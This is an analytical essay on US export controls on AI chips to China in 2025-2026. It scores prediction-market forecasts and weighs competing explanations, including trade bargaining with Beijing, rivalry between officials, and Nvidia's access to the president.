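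No available market price directly shows what traders expected before either of the two main reversals on chip sales to China. Manifold's *NVIDIA blocked from selling H20 chips to China at August end?* (2025) stood at 20%, but traders set that price after Washington had let H20 sales resume. For the H200, the closest evidence is a market on the more powerful Blackwell chips, which appears in a list of related markets beside Manifold's *US bans TSMC from selling advanced AI chips to all Chinese companies*. At some point in 2025, it gave a 44% chance that Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips directly to China before May 2026. Traders had foreseen a large loosening if that price came before Trump's H200 announcement in December, but overestimated how far he would go if it came after. The price had dropped to 11% by February 2026, and Blackwell sales to China stayed barred.

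Traders on Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, bet on deliveries rather than permission. In June 2026 the price implied a 65% chance that H200s would reach mainland China before 2027, according to ClearMarket's *Will Nvidia H200 chips be delivered to China before 2027?*. Licences, payments and chips delivered to Chinese customers elsewhere do not count. Deliveries reported in August suggest the answer will be yes. The traders would then have been right mainly about what Beijing would do, since Washington had approved the sales months before.

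### Odds on state laws and frontier models

Before the Senate vote, many insiders, including Vice President JD Vance and Senator John Cornyn, predicted that the moratorium on state AI laws would not survive, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. They were right about the outcome, but they expected the Senate parliamentarian, who decides whether a provision has enough to do with the budget, to block it. One trader on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025) similarly argued that passing it would in effect mean ending the filibuster. The parliamentarian let it through, which astonished lobbyists who opposed it, and senators then voted 99 to 1 to kill it.

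The very low figures still displayed for this question are not useful as forecasts because they date from after the vote. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) shows 3%, and Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) shows 0.1%.

RAND's crowd was more certain about Congress in general, putting the chance of a federal law regulating AI in 2025 at 1% in both June and December. In March 2026, the Manifold market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* (2025) was at 24%. That deadline is four weeks away, and Congress has not passed preemption.

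Even the people who wrote the forecasting questions did not anticipate how the government would restrict frontier models. In November 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked, in *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025), about controls aimed at frontier AI by the end of July 2026. To qualify, a control had to apply broadly and not to "a single country or entity". Lutnick's letter of June 2026, the most severe restriction of the year, would not have counted because it went to one company.

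The price on Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* rose by about 12 points in May, to around 31%, on news that officials had begun to consider compulsory testing. Trump's June order was voluntary, so it does not appear to meet the market's terms, which run to the end of December. After the recall of Fable 5, a trader on Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject* (2026) estimated a 70% chance that the government would impose a binding restriction on another American model by the end of the year. It had not done so by early December.

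### Who did better

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. RAND's 55% for new export controls in 2025 scores 0.30, and Manifold's 66% for keeping the Diffusion Rule scores 0.44, both worse than a 50% forecast would have scored. RAND's 1% for a federal AI law scores 0.0001.

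"Nothing will pass" is usually a safe forecast for Congress because hundreds of people have to agree before it acts. Chip policy is harder to predict because a president can change it quickly. A government bargaining privately with Beijing would also surprise outsiders, so surprises in chip policy do not prove that the White House had no direction.

Neither group of writers has a strong record. Aschenbrenner was right that security agencies would take a growing part in AI, but wrong about export controls, which are the more direct test of how Washington treats China. Narayanan and Kapoor avoided such mistakes largely by not making forecasts that could fail. The crowds expected officials to act on their promises sooner than they did. Nearly everyone failed to predict the reversals. None of the forecasts here had Washington blocking a chip and allowing it again three months later, or forcing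 a model offline and restoring it within three weeks. The directionless version gives reason to expect such surprises, but nobody used it to predict a specific one.

These conclusions rest on perhaps a dozen forecasts, several from markets with only a handful of traders. The sample is also biased towards forecasts that became well known or happened to leave a record. The scorecard's author adds that concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, which favours numbers about technology over claims about strategy. A single miss at 55% is not much of an error, since a perfectly calibrated crowd would miss 45% of the time at that level.

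## Other explanations for the same record

Most forecasters who missed the reversals on chips were watching AI progress and official promises. They might have done better by watching the trade talks with China, the disputes between departments, or Jensen Huang's visits to the White House. Each of these could explain much of the record without assuming either that officials had a race strategy or that they had no aims.

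### Bargaining with China

Rare earths are metals used in the magnets of motors, missiles and chipmaking machines, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven of them. Some carmakers had to halt production within weeks. Trade negotiators agreed on a framework in June, and in July Washington let Nvidia resume selling the H20.

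In the autumn the two governments bargained directly over export controls. On 29 September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the "affiliates rule", which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned at least half of (MeriTalk). Ten days later China announced much broader rare-earth controls, which covered even some goods made in other countries with Chinese materials. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed on a truce. Under the terms listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China suspended its October controls, and the United States cut tariffs by ten percentage points and suspended the affiliates rule for a year. Trump told reporters that "every year, we'll renegotiate the deal" (Taipei Times, 2025).

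Bargaining explains the suspension of the affiliates rule better than either main reading. A government set on denial would not give up a measure against evasion after six weeks. A government seeking market share for AI chips would gain little from suspending it, because the rule covered controlled goods of every kind. Lindblom's officials might have withdrawn a rule that had failed, but this one had barely operated. Bargaining accounts for both the exchange and the dates. According to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026), BIS later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, the day the tariff truce expires.

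The White House called the deal a "massive victory" for the economy and national security. The claim is boastful, but the case for a pause is reasonable, since American manufacturers could not quickly replace Chinese rare earths and needed time to find other suppliers. Chinese pressure explains only part of the concession. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for new chip controls, but Biden's officials kept the controls. The rare-earth restrictions did more damage than that ban, and Trump was more willing than Biden to negotiate over export controls.

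If bargaining drove chip policy, decisions should follow the trade calendar more closely than news about Chinese technology.

| Decision | Trade relations at the time | News about Chinese AI or chips |
|---|---|---|
| H20 sales stopped, April 2025 | Tariffs and rare-earth controls were escalating | The Chinese developer DeepSeek had released a strong model in January |
| H20 sales allowed, July 2025 | Negotiators had agreed on a framework in June | Nothing that made the chip safer to sell |
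| H200 sales allowed, December 2025 | The truce was less than six weeks old | High official estimates of Huawei's output |
| Rented computing restricted, November 2026 | The truce was in force and a summit was three days away | Chinese companies had been renting chips for years |

In the first three cases, changes in the controls fit the trade calendar, tightening during the escalation and loosening after an agreement. Chinese AI improved throughout the period, so that progress explains the tightening better than the loosening. Timing alone is weak evidence, though, because many decisions would fall close to a summit by chance. Trump and Xi scheduled four meetings for 2026, and the two weeks on either side of each cover nearly a third of the year.

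Bargaining does not explain the rule of November 2026. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected rented data centres abroad to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Threatening that supply during a truce was a serious provocation. AsiaOne noted that Trump had used technology restrictions as leverage before earlier high-level meetings, but there is no public sign that he traded this one for anything.

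The Shenzhen summit of 19 November produced little on chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and that Trump had taken a "very firm line". The main result on AI was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi had made a similar agreement about nuclear weapons in 2024. Trump and Xi had already set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents at their September summit in Washington, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

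China's commerce ministry complained that the November rule violated the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. Instead, five days after the summit, it extended the pause in its minerals ban to 27 January 2027 (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)). Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told The Straits Times that China was being patient while the United States "tries to decide what they want to do". Beijing may be right that the matter is still open. Data centres that already rent to Chinese companies have until 17 February, five weeks after the truce expires, to get licences, so Trump could still bargain over how strictly BIS enforces the rule.

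### How the National Security Strategy ranked AI

A president who traded chip controls for calm relations would have to value something more than a lead in AI. The best official evidence on this is the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), published on 5 December, three days before Trump announced the H200 sales. It says that a strategy must "evaluate, sort, and prioritize", and it lists five vital interests abroad. The last is having American technology and standards "drive the world forward", particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The four listed before it concern the Western Hemisphere, the Indo-Pacific and trade, Europe, and the Middle East.

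Some of the rankings are explicit, though the order of a list may mean nothing. The White House called border security "the primary element of national security" and wanted industrial strength to be the highest priority of economic policy. It also warned against opening the labour market to foreigners in the name of "global talent". When Trump renewed his restrictions on skilled workers in September 2026, a reader of that warning would have been less surprised than a reader of the AI Action Plan.

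The 2025 national security strategy took a milder tone on China than earlier strategies. Trivium China's *Washington reframes competition with China in latest national security strategy* (2025) noted that the White House no longer named China as the main foreign policy challenge and sought a "mutually advantageous" economic relationship. The White House also rejected "the ill-fated concept of global domination", less than five months after its AI plan had announced a race for global AI dominance. Nadia Schadlow, who led the drafting of Trump's 2017 strategy, disagreed that he had softened. In an interview published by the Hudson Institute, she said he still saw China as an economic competitor and a technological challenge.

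Both descriptions can be accurate, because a government can compete with China in technology and still rank that competition below other aims. It is less clear how far this ranking guided departments. Contributors to a Carnegie Endowment review (2026) thought the lack of consultation in drafting the strategy would weaken support for it within the administration, and one thought it was as likely to be forgotten as to become foundational. The strategy is better evidence of what people near the president wanted than of what Commerce or the Pentagon would do.

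### Competition among officials

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison criticised the habit of explaining a government's actions as though one person had chosen them. One of his alternatives, the governmental politics model, treats policy as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs and unequal power, which may produce something none of them wanted. On this account, President Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba resulted from an argument between advisers who favoured an air strike and others who preferred diplomacy.

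Applying the model involves identifying who takes part, what their jobs lead them to want, and which procedures give them a say. Allison called these procedures "action channels". The channel for the Entity List of restricted foreign companies runs through the Commerce Department, which both promotes and controls American exports. Gina Raimondo and Howard Lutnick led the department under presidents with very different views, yet both resisted restrictions that other agencies wanted. That similarity would be unexpected if policy followed a race strategy or had no aim.

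Allison's model also explains the treatment of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China, better than the main readings. Under the denial version of the race reading, Commerce should have listed the company once officials had good evidence, and under the market-share version it had reason to protect a large buyer of American chips. In Allison's model, the evidence matters less than who controls the procedure. Commerce held out against four agencies for months. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that Commerce added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities to the list on 23 November 2026, a week after publishing a chip rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. The scandal over Huang's affair probably helped Commerce's opponents win, so the directionless version can explain part of this too.

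Bessent fits the model badly. He led the trade talks with China, a job that should have made him wary of provoking Beijing, but he pressed for the listing while Lutnick resisted. He may have found the intelligence persuasive, or wanted to weaken a rival in the cabinet.

Competition among officials cannot explain the government's share of revenue from chip sales. No department is known to have asked for it, and Trump says he negotiated it himself. This fits the political scientist Stephen Krasner's 1972 objection that presidents choose their officials and decide whom to hear, so bargaining between offices matters most where the president allows it. Trump left the departments to fight over foreign data centres but settled the H200 question himself.

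### Nvidia's access and the AI developers' case

Huang had unusually good access to the president. He was a late addition to the group that travelled with Trump to Beijing in May 2026 (The News International's *Trump’s Beijing summit 2026*), and in October Trump gave him the National Medal of Science. After Huang resigned in November, Trump set out to get him reinstated despite concerns in his own security agencies, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026). Nvidia's board took him back on 23 November, the day Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed. It said it was relying on assurances from "senior levels of the United States government" that he posed no security risk (quoted in Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*).

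Trump defended his intervention by saying that losing Huang was the threat, because the American economy needed his leadership. Nvidia was also one of Trump's three largest individual shareholdings at the end of 2025, worth between $12.5 million and $58 million (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang*). The White House says that outside advisers manage his investments without his direction, and Gioino found nothing in the disclosures to contradict this. The holding is a conflict of interest, but it does not show why he acted.

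Nvidia also approached officials below the president. In August 2025 its general counsel emailed the Commerce agents investigating Megaspeed, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had permitted the contact. The agents declined to meet, and Kessler told them to follow the rules strictly, a Commerce official said. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), which gives this account, also relies on the *Times* and its unnamed sources. No charges were public by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The emails show that Nvidia tried to influence the investigation, but not that it succeeded.

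The government's income from the sales is a weaker motive than it first appears. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in its best quarter, and 25 per cent of that is $600 million. Even if the companies had delivered all 879,868 approved chips at an assumed $30,000 each, the government would have collected about $6.6 billion, or roughly 0.1 per cent of a year's federal revenue. The payment makes more sense as something Trump could present as a good deal than as a way to fund the government.

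"Industry" is also too broad, because chip sellers and AI developers want different things. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and its allies expect this process to soon make a lead in AI decisive, so they want tighter controls now. They also argue that American developers can slow down for safety only if China does too. Huang and others expect gradual progress and, like David Sacks, want to keep China dependent on American chips.

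Each company benefits from the policy it argues for. Nvidia gains another large market, while Anthropic gets weaker Chinese competitors and less competition for scarce chips. Their arguments may still be correct and sincere, but because both companies have something to gain, anyone who explains the policy by lobbying has to say beforehand which company will win. Access to the president predicts the winner better than agreement with his stated goal does. Anthropic shared his goal of staying ahead of China, and the administration still blacklisted it and took its best models offline.

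Industry influence best explains the Justice Department's support for xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI nudity tools. The decision had nothing to do with China, and neither race nor compromise accounts for it, but xAI wanted the law gone and its owner had advised Trump. Influence does not explain why Blackwell chips stayed barred from China. Nvidia wanted to sell a reduced version there and was not allowed to, even though its chief executive had the best access to the administration of anyone in the industry.

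### Rivals to muddling through, or parts of it

Allison's model and industry influence mostly explain how muddling through works. Lindblom would have regarded quarrelling departments and lobbying companies as normal. He expected policy to emerge as interests adjusted to one another, which he later called "partisan mutual adjustment", and thought most important interests had some agency looking out for them. Allison's model describes much the same process inside the executive branch, and the industry-influence explanation adds some of the participants outside it.

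They also show why it worked less well than Lindblom hoped in 1959. Adjustment keeps steps small only if the participants need one another's consent, and on chip exports Trump rarely needed anyone's. The participants also had unequal power. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Lindblom argued that business holds a "privileged position" because governments depend on companies for jobs and investment. Nvidia, whose share price could move the whole stock market, is an extreme case.

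Bargaining with China is more of a rival explanation. If Trump regularly gave up export controls to keep trade calm, he had a realized strategy that ranked trade peace above the lead in AI. The truce and the National Security Strategy support that reading, while the November rule and the ban on Blackwell sales count against it. If he instead had no fixed ranking and responded to whichever pressure was greater, Beijing was one more party to the adjustment.

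On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group said it expected a "muddled path" to continue, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and because tech advisers gain and lose influence in the White House. It also modelled two policies that would be more consistent. In one, Trump makes deals and lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers. In the other, the government enforces strict controls and withdraws the H200 licences.

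| Chinese chip production by 2030 | US computing power relative to China's, with deals | With strict controls |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

On these estimates, the choice of policy matters far more if China struggles to make its own chips. Washington cannot know in advance whether it will, and Beijing's decision to turn away H200s makes sense only if Beijing expects China to succeed.
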